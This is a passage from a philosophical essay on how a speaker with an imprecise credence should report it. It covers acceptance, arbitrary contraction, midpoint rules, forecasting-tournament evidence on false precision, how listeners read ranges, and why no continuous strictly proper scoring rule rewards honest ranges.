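Lennertz explains this kind of identification as acceptance, which the philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen distinguish from belief. To accept a claim is to take it for granted for some purpose. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Someone planning a building project can accept that every subcontractor will charge the highest price in their estimate. Beliefs aim at the truth, are not normally under our direct control, and ought to fit together across contexts. What people accept can depend on their practical needs, is partly up to them, and may differ between contexts. On Lennertz's account, when A identifies with 0.55, A accepts that the probability of sardines is 0.55, while A's credence still spans 0.4 to 0.7.

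Whether A can sincerely report the adopted number depends on whether Lennertz or Moss is right. Moss considers the rival view that people have exact credences that change over time. Moss calls the contrast between the credence you have and the credence you identify with "a distinction without a difference". If Moss is right, A comes to have a credence of 0.55 by identifying with it, and "55 per cent" reports it correctly. Lennertz replies that there is a difference, because the imprecise credence remains throughout.

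Lennertz has the better argument. On both days in Moss's example, you would still tell a close friend that you couldn't really say where your mother would be happier. The number you act on is a working assumption. Presenting it as your degree of confidence would be misleading, just as it would be for a lawyer who assumes a client's innocence for the defence to tell a friend that the client is innocent.

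An accepted number can be far from the speaker's credence. In one of Lennertz's cases, you have lost your keys and are between 1 and 5 per cent confident that they are in your office. Your partner won't help you search unless you accept that the probability is 25 per cent, and you need the help, so you accept it. Lennertz thinks this is rational. If you say "25 per cent" to your partner as you plan the search, you mislead nobody. But if you say it to a colleague who is deciding whether to drive to the office and look, you overstate your confidence at least fivefold. Both reports pass the test of adoption, but only your partner knows that you adopted the number for the sake of the search. A speaker can easily make this clear by saying "Let's call it 25 per cent" or "I'm working on 25 per cent".

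In another case, you have strong evidence about whether your team won last night. You know it makes a win either 99 per cent or 1 per cent likely, but you can't work out which. You will win $100 if you guess the result correctly, and for $20 you can first phone a friend who knows it. Calling guarantees you $80. If a win is 99 per cent likely, guessing "won" is worth $99, and if it is 1 per cent likely, guessing "lost" is worth $99. So whichever probability is right, you should guess at once, although paying for the call seems sensible. Lennertz's solution is to accept a probability of around 50 per cent, which makes a guess worth only $50 and the call the better choice.

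This is a good way to make the decision, but "50 per cent" would be a poor report of your confidence. A listener would assume that the evidence was balanced or that you had none, when you have very strong evidence that you can't interpret. They might not ask to see it.

### Settling on a number arbitrarily

A speaker who accepts a number still has a range as their credence. Speaker A might instead replace the range with a credence of exactly 0.55, without any new evidence. Builes and colleagues call this contraction, and call the opposite change, from an exact credence to a range that contains it, dilation. They argue that someone who cares only about accuracy may contract but should never dilate.

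They judge a credence by the guesses it permits. Suppose you must guess either that it will rain tomorrow or that a fair coin will land heads. If you are more confident of one, you have to guess that one. Otherwise, you may guess either.

If you must guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads, and your credence in rain is exactly 0.4, you should guess heads. If that credence dilated to a range from 0.3 to 0.7, you would also be free to guess rain, which you now consider the worse guess. Dilation can only add guesses you now consider worse, so you have a reason to avoid it.

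Contraction has no such drawback. If A has to guess between sardines and heads, A may guess either. After contracting to 0.55, A would have to guess sardines, but A already thought that guess no worse than heads. Since contraction only removes options, A has no accuracy-based reason to resist it. Builes and colleagues compare A to someone who would enjoy any kind of evening out and so can leave the choice to a fussy friend. The fussy friend would be unwise to leave the choice to that person, who might pick something the friend dislikes.

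The ban on dilation matters because without it people could reason their way to any credence they liked. Builes and colleagues imagine Delia, who would enjoy believing that there is intelligent life on other planets. Her credence is 0.1, as her evidence supports, but she widens it to the whole range from 0 to 1 and then narrows it to 0.9. Their argument rules out the first step.

If A contracts to 0.55, then "55 per cent" passes the usual test with no gap between the report and A's credence. But A could just as rationally have contracted to 0.41 or 0.69 and reported that number just as sincerely. The listener would learn which number A had settled on, but nothing more about the neighbour's cupboard. If A said 0.41 and someone else said 0.69, the listener might easily think they disagreed about the evidence, when both had the same evidence and had only settled on different numbers.

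Builes and colleagues acknowledge that many people will find arbitrary contraction hard to accept. Their defence depends on treating an imprecise credence as a lack of commitment, since someone who hasn't committed to a view has no reason to avoid committing to one. On Joyce's account, A's range looks more like a commitment to the view that the evidence is too incomplete to support any single value. Builes and colleagues consider this possibility, but they don't see how such a commitment would rule out an exact credence on grounds of accuracy. Still, a speaker who thinks the evidence calls for a range has a reason not to contract, even if that reason doesn't concern accuracy.

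If A's credence that there are sardines is a range, saying "55 per cent" does not by itself narrow it to 0.55. We can check this by offering A a choice between a ticket that pays £100 if there are sardines and one that pays £100 if a coin with a 53 per cent chance of heads lands heads. If A's credence is now 0.55, A will prefer the sardine ticket, but will prefer the coin ticket if the chance of heads rises to 57 per cent. If A is as undecided as before in both cases, A has said "55 per cent" without coming to believe it. This is probably what usually happens when someone presses a speaker for a number.

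### The midpoint as a default

A speaker who has to choose one number might reasonably choose the midpoint of their range, because it minimizes the largest possible gap between the report and their credence. If the range is 0.4 to 0.7, a report of 0.55 is at most 0.15 from any value in it, while a report of 0.45 can be as far as 0.25 away. Choosing the midpoint also gives the speaker less room to pick a number that suits their interests.

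For a single yes-or-no question, the midpoint is coherent too. If the range for a claim runs from l to u, the range for its negation runs from 1 − u to 1 − l. The midpoints are (l + u)/2 and 1 − (l + u)/2, which add to 1, so A can say 55 per cent for sardines and 45 per cent for no sardines without contradiction.

The midpoint rule can give incoherent probabilities when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose a tin has lost its label, and you know that it contains sardines, beans or peaches but have no idea which. On some views, your credence in each should span the whole range from 0 to 1. Each midpoint is then 50 per cent, so the three add up to 150 per cent. They should add up to 100, because exactly one of the three claims is true. If you priced bets by these numbers, you would pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the tin contains sardines, and the same for beans and for peaches.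 You would spend £1.50 and get £1 back whatever was in the tin. Lennertz credits Joyce and Moss with observing that the midpoint rule is incoherent as a general rule for decisions.

Each report is unobjectionable by itself, because some function in your credal set gives 0.5 to sardines, some function gives 0.5 to beans, and some function gives 0.5 to peaches. But no function gives 0.5 to all three, so your three answers together can't express any single state of belief, even one of those you are undecided between.

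You could say "a third" for each of the three possibilities, which is coherent. But if you distinguished baked beans from kidney beans and treated all four possibilities alike, your answer for sardines would fall to a quarter, although you had learned nothing about the tin. A speaker who has to answer several related questions with single numbers does better to choose one probability function from the set and take every answer from it. That keeps the answers consistent, but the choice of function is arbitrary.

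### False precision

Numbers in ordinary speech are often approximate. Nobody would call it dishonest to say that a train takes two hours when it takes an hour and 56 minutes. In an example from Lennertz, complex weather models leave you between 51.073 and 54.924 per cent confident of rain. To decide whether to carry a heavy umbrella on a hike, you accept a probability of 50 per cent, because it makes the calculation easier and will hardly affect the result. If a fellow hiker asks about the chance of rain, "50 per cent" seems an honest answer even though it lies outside your range. "54.917 per cent" lies inside the range but would make the models' forecast sound more precise than it is.

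Loose speech is less of an excuse for A, because "about 55 per cent" suggests something like 50 to 60 per cent and A's range is three times as wide. "55.2 per cent" would be worse, since a listener would reasonably assume that A had calculated it and had a reason to prefer it to 54. Avoiding digits wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because "more likely than not" still expresses an opinion that A doesn't have.

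American intelligence analysts have long worried that readers infer too much from numbers. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council explained that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend" (quoted in Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). But words can also mislead. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30 per cent, but their written advice to President Kennedy said that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report said that they expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable.

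Friedman and colleagues tested whether such verbal categories discard useful information. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 forecasters gave numerical probabilities for 380 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. Accuracy was measured by squared error, so a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then divided the probability scale into a few categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much the error increased.

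Two categories match phrases such as "we judge that", which convey only that a claim is probably true. Three categories match low, moderate and high confidence. Seven categories match scales of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the average increase in error for all the forecasters, for those who had no training and worked alone, and for the "superforecasters", the top-performing 2 per cent each year.

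| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in the 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' figures look so large partly because their errors were already small. If a superforecaster gives 0.98 to an event that happens, the squared error is 0.0004. With two categories, 0.98 becomes 0.75 and the error becomes 0.0625, more than 150 times as large. The median increases are smaller, at 142 per cent for two categories and 55 per cent for three.

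The losses were also much smaller near the middle of the scale. When Friedman and colleagues used seven equal categories, superforecasters' error rose by an average of 86 per cent for forecasts in the highest and lowest categories but by only 1.8 per cent for forecasts between 0.43 and 0.56. A's "55 per cent" falls in that band, so this evidence suggests that rounding it to "about even" would lose little accuracy.

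These results make it unlikely that the forecasters were choosing their numbers arbitrarily. If someone's credence spans 0.4 to 0.7 and they pick a number from that range at random, the exact figure is noise, and rounding it should on average make their forecasts slightly more accurate. Across the tournament, rounding made forecasts less accurate, so the numbers contained information that the categories lost. Most of the numbers were fairly coarse, though, with about half of all forecasts at multiples of 10 per cent and another quarter at other multiples of 5 per cent.

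Barbara Mellers, one of the study's authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that verbal phrases and scales with too few categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate. This is a good reason to prefer "55 per cent" to "a fair chance", but not to "between 40 and 70 per cent", because the study compared the forecasters' numbers only with fixed categories and not with ranges they had chosen themselves.

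Unlike speakers in ordinary conversation, the tournament's forecasters also had to enter a single figure, so nobody who knew the rules could infer from "55 per cent" that a forecaster's credence was exact. If A's questioner would have been equally happy with a range, the same answer is more likely to suggest that A's credence is exact.

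## Stating a range, and what listeners take it to mean

Even when a range matches the speaker's credence, a listener often can't tell what the speaker means, because other speakers use the same words for quite different states of mind. Suppose speaker A's credence spans exactly 40 to 70 per cent, and the questioner is happy to hear a range. The answer "40 to 70 per cent" then looks like the report A should give. It adds no opinion that A lacks, and it leaves out only what two numbers can't express, such as A's view that beans are likelier than sardines.

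### Five things "40 to 70 per cent" can mean

| What the speaker is reporting | A fuller wording | Does the speaker have an exact credence? |
|---|---|---|
| An imprecise credence | "I'm between 40 and 70 per cent confident, and no number in between is more my view than the rest." | No |
| An unknown frequency or chance | "Somewhere between 40 and 70 per cent of the homes in this street have sardines." | Possibly |
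| A forecast of a later credence | "If I thought about it for another hour, I'd probably end up between 40 and 70 per cent." | Possibly |
| Poor access to an exact credence | "I have a definite level of confidence, but I can only tell that it's between 40 and 70 per cent." | Yes |
| Disagreement among experts | "Her sister says 40 per cent and her cleaner says 70." | Possibly |

Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, gives an example of poor access to one's own credence. You have five seconds to say how confident you are that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will give 425 heads. You may know the formula, but in that time the best you can do is something like "less than 1 per cent". On some views of what a credence is, you are then estimating your own credence.

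A range that summarises disagreement can hide how opinion is divided. If half a panel of experts says 40 per cent and the other half says 70, "40 to 70 per cent" suggests that the experts share an uncertainty none of them feels. It also leaves out that nobody chose a number in between, which a listener might want to know.

### An exact credence with a wide interval

The difference between a credence and an unknown chance is easiest to see with the coin from a factory that can make coins of any bias. Suppose you treat every bias as equally likely. Your credence in heads is then the average of all the possible biases, from 0 to 1:

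∫₀¹ p dp = 1/2.

Suppose your credence that a coin will land heads is exactly 0.5, but you are very unsure of the coin's bias, and your 90 per cent interval for it runs from 0.05 to 0.95. The 50 per cent is your confidence in heads, while the interval describes what you know about the coin. If someone asked about heads and you gave the interval, they might think you had no definite view. But you would rather bet on heads with a coin known to have a 51 per cent chance of heads than with this one. Someone whose credence in heads really spanned 0.05 to 0.95 would have no preference between the two.

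If you now watch the coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses, your credence in heads is still 0.5, but the interval for the bias shrinks to about 0.42 to 0.58. The width of the interval depends on how much evidence you have about the coin. It doesn't show whether your credence is exact.

A forecast of your later credence is also different, because it depends on what you expect to learn. In each of these cases, your credence in heads on the next toss starts at exactly 0.5.

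| What you are about to learn | Where your credence might go |
|---|---|
| The result of one earlier toss | 1/3 or 2/3 |
| The results of ten earlier tosses | One of eleven values from 1/12 to 11/12 |
| The coin's exact bias | Probably between 0.05 and 0.95 |
| The result of the next toss itself | 0 or 1 |

The probability-weighted average of the possible later credences is 0.5 in every row. A consistent speaker's current credence must equal this average, because a speaker who expected their credence to rise on average should already have raised it. So when a speaker means "40 to 70 per cent" as a forecast of their later credence, their current credence need not be the midpoint. If they think they will end up at either 40 or 70 per cent, and that 70 is twice as likely, their credence should now be 60 per cent.

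### Where the range begins and ends

A range spares A the choice between 54 and 55 per cent, but Carr objects that A must still choose between 40 and 41 for the lower end. DiGiovanni (2025) defends imprecise credences in *Should you go with your best guess?* and admits that their endpoints are arbitrary. He replies that a range at least reduces the arbitrariness, and that having to make some arbitrary choices is no reason to make all of them arbitrarily.

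Lyon attributes the blurred ends of the range to vague evidence. If you know that an urn holds 100 balls, of which exactly 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in some unknown proportion, many philosophers would say that your credence in drawing a blue ball should span 0 to 0.7. If you know only that *about* 30 are black, the upper end can't be exactly 0.7, and no other exact figure seems right either. Lyon thinks most real evidence is like this, because so much of it comes from what people tell us in vague language.

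A range can still be a good enough description, as "about 40 to 70 per cent" seems to be for A. But the philosopher Patrick Maher, whom Lyon quotes, objects that for some claims, such as that there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, the ends are too blurred for any range to be very accurate.

The width matters more than the exact endpoints. If A said "50 to 60 per cent", A would be claiming to think sardines more likely than heads on a coin weighted to land heads 45 per cent of the time, but A has no opinion on that. "10 to 90 per cent" is too wide. It includes every value in A's credence, so A would be saying nothing false, but a listener would conclude that A has almost no view, when A would in fact reject both 20 and 80 per cent.

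Checking the range against the facts won't necessarily expose this. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proposes a calibration test for ranges. A speaker passes if the number of true claims in a set lies between the sum of the speaker's lower numbers and the sum of the upper numbers. If A says "40 to 70 per cent" about each of ten neighbours, A passes if between four and seven of them have sardines. Saying "0 to 100 per cent" about each neighbour would always pass, while saying "54 to 56 per cent" would always fail, because no whole number lies between 5.4 and 5.6.

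### An exact number and its resilience

Gregory Lewis, one of the people DiGiovanni is answering, recommends instead that you give an exact best guess and then say how resilient it is. Suppose your best guess is a 12 per cent chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. You might say "10 per cent" to avoid sounding too sure, but anyone who uses that figure in a longer calculation will start with a number a sixth below your best guess. "Roughly 10 per cent" isn't much better, because listeners can't tell whether you would rule out 30. Lewis would prefer you to say that it's 12 per cent, but that you would expect to move by 6 points if you spent another five hours on the question.

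Lewis also suggests comparing yourself with a better judge, for example by giving an interval for what a typical superforecaster would say. One advantage of predicting how much your credence will change is that you can check the prediction later. Lewis accepts that the extra detail isn't worth the trouble when little depends on the number.

This report also distinguishes a speaker's present credence from their forecast of a later one. One commenter on Lewis's proposal uses "30 to 50 per cent" to mean that they are 80 per cent sure their credence would end up in that range after more thought. The commenter points out that someone who says this could have an exact credence of about 37 per cent at the time. But a listener who heard only the range couldn't tell.

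Other commenters worry that strangers will hear "12 per cent", take the speaker for an expert and ignore the rest. Lewis replies that if people are going to fix on a number anyway, it might as well be the most accurate one available.

DiGiovanni objects that resilience is the wrong thing for someone in A's position to report. An imprecise credence is a suspension of judgement that may survive any amount of thought, not an exact credence that would move easily or an estimate of where more thought would lead. One sign of it is insensitivity to small improvements, which A showed when choosing between the sardine and coin tickets. In DiGiovanni's example, you can't say whether a pause in AI development would make an existential catastrophe less likely, although you give some weight to the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter in favour of a pause. If you still can't say when there are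 40,000 signatures, your credence wasn't a fragile 0.5, which the extra signatures would have raised.

Lyon's urn with exactly 30 black balls shows how a statement of resilience can mislead. Thinking longer won't narrow your credence in blue, because you lack information about the balls. If you said "35 per cent, and another hour's thought wouldn't change my mind", you would sound as sure of your number as someone talking about a fair coin. It would be much better to say that counting the balls could move the figure anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent. A speaker who reports resilience therefore has to say what might move the credence. Even then, the report presents 35 per cent as your present credence, which is false if your credence is the whole range.

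Lewis also appeals to the record of forecasters, whose exact numbers on hard geopolitical questions do better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that giving a range is not the same as picking a number at random, so this record doesn't show that exact numbers are better than ranges. The record may also be a poor guide to very different questions, such as those about the far future. Both replies are fair, but Lewis still has a practical point. If A's best guess contains any information, a listener who hears only the range doesn't get it. DiGiovanni allows that A could favour one number when forced to choose, and denies only that this number must be A's credence, so A could offer it as a guess.

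Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, tries to show that nearly everyone already accepts some imprecision. Clifton's example is that nobody would say the chance of rain is 0.50496847, and it wouldn't help to add that leaving out digits throws away information. A commenter replies that the number sounds silly only because so many digits suggest an extremely resilient credence. Since this explains just as well why the number sounds silly, the example doesn't settle whether credences are imprecise.

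Lewis's report suits a practised forecaster who has weighed the evidence, settled on 12 per cent and would bet accordingly. It also suits anyone whose range is a forecast of their later credence, or a margin of error around an exact credence they can't quite identify. Speaker A does better to give only the range, perhaps adding that more thought wouldn't narrow it.

### What people do when a survey allows a range

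Most surveys can't show how many people are in A's position, because they ask for a single number. For *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2019), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari added follow-up questions to the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a US survey of people aged 50 and over. They analysed the answers of 1,255 people who had never had a diagnosis of dementia. The interviewer asked each person for the percentage chance that they would develop it one day, then asked those who gave a number whether it was exact, rounded or approximate. Those who had rounded or approximated could answer again with either a number or a range. People who had said "don't know" because they were unsure of the chances could also give a range.

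After these questions, Giustinelli and colleagues classed 49.2 per cent of respondents as having a precise probability and 46.5 per cent as having an imprecise one. The remaining 4.4 per cent fitted neither group. Nearly a third of those with a precise probability had rounded it at first. The median range was 20 points wide, but about a tenth were at least 80 points wide.

The number people gave first was a poor guide to their range. Of the 442 who gave a number and then a range, only 11 per cent had started with the midpoint of the range. For 31 per cent, the first number was outside the range, usually by more than 5 points. But of the 78 people who volunteered a range and then had to choose a number, over 90 per cent chose one inside the range.

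The survey gives little support to some researchers' suggestion that people say "50 per cent" when they have no idea. Of those who first said "50", 47.6 per cent turned out to have an imprecise probability, almost the same share as in the whole sample. Among those who first said "0", the share was only 15.5 per cent.

These differences can affect predictions about what people will do. Suppose someone would buy long-term care insurance if they thought their chance of dementia was above 35 per cent. If they first say "30 per cent", an economist would predict that they won't buy it. If they then give a range of 30 to 50 per cent, the economist can no longer predict from their answer whether they will.

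Giustinelli and colleagues assume that the later answer is the person's true belief, though they admit they can't observe the thinking behind it. But some respondents may have meant the share of people like them who develop dementia, and others may have changed their minds between questions. The interviewer's examples may also have influenced how wide the ranges were. One example was "between 30 and 40 percent", and more than a quarter of the ranges were exactly 10 points wide. The survey is strong evidence that many people will give a range when they can, but weaker evidence that nearly half of the respondents have imprecise credences.

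### A best guess together with a range

Lyon thinks a number gives the location of a vague credence and a range gives its spread. Lyon draws their own credence in rain as a curve over the values from 0 to 1, with a peak at 0.8 and a fall on both sides. The higher the curve at a value, the more fully that value belongs to the credence. Lyon's credence is then summarized well by 0.8 for its location and 0.55 to 0.95 for its spread. Someone who heard only the range might take its midpoint, 0.75, as the peak, which would be slightly too low. Lyon insists that the curve's heights are not probabilities. Carr would disagree, since Carr treats such weights as credences about what the evidence supports.

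If a narrow range is a sign of more specific evidence, then people with narrower ranges should count for more when we combine several people's estimates. Lyon gives each person a weight of 1 − (u − l), where l and u are the ends of their range. The combined estimate is the weighted average of their best guesses. Suppose Ann's best guess is 0.8, with a range from 0.7 to 0.9, and Bob's is 0.4, with a range from 0.1 to 0.9. Ann's weight is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2, so the combined estimate is

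(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.72,

whereas a simple average would be 0.6.

Lyon tested this on 350 people recruited online in the United States, who answered 30 questions about future events, including political news, album sales and the Academy Awards. For each event, they gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Giving more weight to best guesses with narrower ranges reduced the squared error by an average of 7.6 per cent, compared with a simple average of the best guesses. When Lyon used the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses, with the same weights, the improvement was 4.8 per cent.

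The best guesses therefore contained information that the midpoints lacked, and the widths added more, which is a good argument for asking for both a best guess and a range. These results don't show that the participants' credences were vague, because people with exact credences might also give narrower ranges when they knew more. The weights may also have helped partly by moving the group's estimate away from the middle, since ranges tend to be narrower near 0 and 1, where there is less room.

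### What listeners hear

Most experiments on how people understand ranges concern quantities, such as temperatures. In *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed people forecasts from two teams of scientists, such as warming of 1.1 to 6.4 degrees from one team and 2.2 to 5.4 degrees from the other. Most participants thought the wider forecast conveyed more uncertainty. But when asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40 per cent chose the wider one, although it includes every value in the narrower one. A speaker who widens a range to be safe may therefore sound less reliable.

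How listeners interpret a wide range also depends on where they think the uncertainty comes from. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reports that listeners can take a wide range for the price of a flight as a sign that the speaker knows how prices vary, but a wide range for the distance to the destination as a sign of ignorance. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern among 299 people who compared an exact forecast with a range. In one scenario, one financial adviser predicted that an investment would grow to $6,000, and another predicted $5,000 to $7,000. Participants judged which estimate was more credible, accurate, careful, honest and realistic. The more they saw the outcome as random and the less they saw it as knowable, the more they favoured the range. The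 correlations were between 0.35 and 0.43 across the three scenarios, on investments, builders' bids and the climate. The contents of a neighbour's cupboard are knowable, so A's range may get less credit for honesty than the same range for next month's weather.

Listeners can check a range for a quantity once they learn its actual value. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, found that people judged forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions to be accurate if the outcome fell anywhere within the range, with little regard to how close it was to the most likely value. A range of probabilities for a single event can't be checked this way. If a speaker says the chance that there are sardines in the cupboard is between 40 and 70 per cent, opening the cupboard reveals only whether there are sardines, and not a probability that listeners could compare with the range.

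People also disagree about which values in a range are most likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found similar disagreement for ranges of quantities and ranges of probabilities. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, their participants split fairly evenly between treating all the values as equally likely and treating the middle values as more likely, while a few thought the ends were more likely. Later work by the same team found that people's motives and worldviews affected how they read a range.

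The evidence on numerical skill is mixed. Dieckmann and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers were more likely to favour the middle of a range, but *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that such people were more likely to treat the values as about equally likely.

When Dieckmann and colleagues added a best estimate to the range, more people thought the middle values were more likely. But a best estimate doesn't always prevent misunderstanding. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early study by Johnson and Slovic, who told members of the public that a chemical in drinking water would most likely give cancer to one person in a million, but that the risk could be anything from zero to ten in a million. About half of the respondents thought the highest figure was correct.

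Lyon's credence in rain has a peak, so adding "80 per cent" to the range would help listeners understand it. A's credence has no peak, so if A said "40 to 70 per cent, probably about 55", many listeners would wrongly conclude that A thought the middle values more likely than the ends. A could prevent this by saying "40 to 70 per cent, and I don't favour any number in that range".

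## Whether scoring rules can reward an honest range

A listener may worry that speaker A will distort an answer such as "40 to 70 per cent" to look clever or stay out of trouble. For exact numbers, a well-known remedy is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a confidence report once the truth is known. Under some scoring rules, speakers who want a good grade do best by reporting the credence they have. Finding a rule that does this for ranges is much harder.

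### How the Brier rule rewards an exact credence

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier rule, which uses squared error. A speaker who reports q loses (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. By the same algebra as for Krauss's expected damage, a speaker with a credence of p expects to lose

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

When the loss is the squared distance from the truth, a speaker with credence p who reports q expects to lose p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is smallest when q equals p. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 by saying "70 per cent" and 0.25 by saying either "50 per cent" or "90 per cent". A rule is strictly proper if reporting the speaker's true credence gives a better expected score than any other report, and merely proper if other reports can tie with it. Some natural rules are neither, such as one whose loss is the plain distance from the truth. Under that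 rule, the same speaker expects to lose 0.42 by saying "70 per cent" and only 0.30 by saying "100 per cent".

De Finetti came to prefer scoring to his betting method because the person who names the rate in a bet may try to exploit an opponent, and a forecaster facing a Brier loss has no opponent. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe a version of the betting method in which the bookmaker names the rate and a gambler then chooses the stake. The bookmaker thinks the fair rate is 0.50 but is confident that the gambler puts it at 0.75, so the bookmaker names 0.70, expecting the gambler to buy at the inflated price.

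You can think of a Brier loss as the result of many small bets on tickets that pay £1 if the claim is true, sold at every price from nothing to £1. Reporting 0.55 amounts to buying every ticket priced below 55p and refusing the rest. If the claim is false, you lose what you paid, and if it is true, you miss the profit on the tickets you refused. When the tickets are spread evenly over the prices, these losses are proportional to 0.55² and 0.45². A is in difficulty because A has no opinion about tickets priced between 40p and 70p.

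### What the Brier rule does to a speaker with a range

If A must report a single number, A's expected loss depends on which value in the range we use to calculate it.

| A's report | Loss expected at 0.40 | Loss expected at 0.55 | Loss expected at 0.70 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 0.2400 | 0.2700 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 |
| 50 per cent | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 55 per cent | 0.2625 | 0.2475 | 0.2325 | 0.2625 |
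| 70 per cent | 0.3300 | 0.2700 | 0.2100 | 0.3300 |

Each member of A's committee wants A to report that member's own number, so no report is best for all of them. If A follows maximin, which minimises the worst expected loss, A will say "50 per cent" and lose 0.25 whatever is in the cupboard. By the same rule, someone whose credence spans 0.6 to 0.9 will say "60 per cent". The worst expected loss for that report is 0.24, compared with 0.2625 for the midpoint, 75 per cent.

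Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove the general result in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. Under the Brier rule, a maximin speaker reports 0.5 if the range contains it and otherwise reports the end of the range nearest to 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the rule, not the speaker. Under another strictly proper rule they describe, with losses of 1 − 3q² + 2q³ and 2q³, the safe number is about 0.577, so A would say "58 per cent" instead. A listener who hears "50 per cent" under the Brier rule can't tell whether the speaker has a credence of exactly 0.5, a range like A's, or no view at all.

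At any value p in the range, the expected loss from A's report q is (p − q)² more than the loss from the best report. The midpoint, 55 per cent, minimises the largest gap between p and q, so it also minimises the largest excess loss. A speaker who wants to limit this excess, or regret, will give a different number from one who wants to limit the loss itself, although they have the same credence and face the same rule.

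Levi's more permissive decision rule allows any option that is best according to at least one member of the committee, so A may report any number from 0.4 to 0.7 and no others. Schervish and colleagues point out that the permitted reports are then exactly the speaker's set of credences, even if that set has gaps. Suppose you find a coin outside a factory that makes only two kinds, one landing heads a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time. If your credence consists of just those two values, you may report 25 or 75 per cent but not 50. A questioner who could discover every number you were willing to report would know your credence completely. But one report reveals only one of those numbers, and your Brier loss gives you no reason to list the others.

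### Grading the range itself

A questioner could instead ask for both ends of the range and score them together. The difficulty is deciding how much to penalize a wider range.

Suppose A reports a range from l to u. Seidenfeld and colleagues begin with a rule that scores whichever end is more favourable, so the loss is (1 − u)² if the claim is true and l² if it is false. Anyone can get a perfect score under this rule by saying "0 to 100 per cent". For any constant k, adding a penalty of k(u − l) for the width of the range still leaves some speaker with a reason to misreport.

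| Charge | Who has a reason to misreport |
|---|---|
| 0 × width | Everyone, since "0 to 100 per cent" always loses nothing |
| 0.3 × width | A speaker with a credence of exactly 0.5, who expects to lose 0.25 by saying so and 0.21 by saying "30 to 70 per cent" |
| 0.5 × width | A, whose honest range loses 0.24 if there are sardines and 0.31 if there are none, while "53 per cent" loses 0.22 and 0.28 |
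| 1 × width | A, whose honest range loses 0.39 or 0.46, while "50 per cent" loses 0.25 either way |

A light charge rewards false vagueness, and a heavy one rewards false precision.

Betting doesn't solve the problem either. A could offer to buy a sardine ticket for 40p and to sell one for 70p. But Schervish and colleagues note that if A suspects the other party has looked in the cupboard, the safe course is to offer to buy for nothing and sell for £1. Nobody could then learn anything about A's credence from the prices.

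### The impossibility theorem

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, prove a slightly more general version and set out its assumptions:

- The loss is a single number.
- It depends only on the report and on whether the claim is true.
- It is continuous, so a small change to the range makes only a small change to the loss.
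- A speaker may give any report that does at least as well as the honest one both if the claim is true and if it is false.
- The honest range is the only report that the speaker may give.

The proof has two steps. The first starts with two different ranges that lose the same amount if the claim is true. One of them must lose no more than the other if the claim is false, and it then does at least as well in both cases. A speaker whose honest report is the other range could give this one instead and do no worse, which contradicts the last assumption. With a charge of 1 × width, for example, A's range of "40 to 70 per cent" and a range of "45 to 80 per cent" both lose 0.39 if the claim is true. If it is false, A's range loses 0.46 and the other loses about 0.55. Someone whose credence spans 0.45 to 0.8 therefore does at least as well by giving A's range.

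So every range needs its own loss for the case where the claim is true. The second step shows that this is impossible. A report of "40 to 70 per cent" can be changed gradually to "50 to 80 per cent" by raising either the lower end first or the upper end first. The two routes have the same starting loss and the same final loss. Since the loss can't jump, each route must pass through every value in between, so two different ranges, one on each route, must have the same loss. (If the starting and final losses are equal, the starting and final ranges are already such a pair.) This problem doesn't arise for exact numbers because there is only one direct route from 40 to 50 per cent.

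### Giving up an assumption

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove that if a scoring rule gives up continuity to reward honest ranges, then in every region of possible ranges, however small, some tiny change would have to make the loss jump. Jumps at only a few special places, such as where a range shrinks to an exact number, would be reasonable, but they aren't enough. They also show that allowing infinite losses doesn't help.

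Seidenfeld and colleagues give up the single number. They grade the two ends separately, with the following losses.

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end, l | (1 − l)² | 1 + l² |
| Upper end, u | 1 + (1 − u)² | u² |

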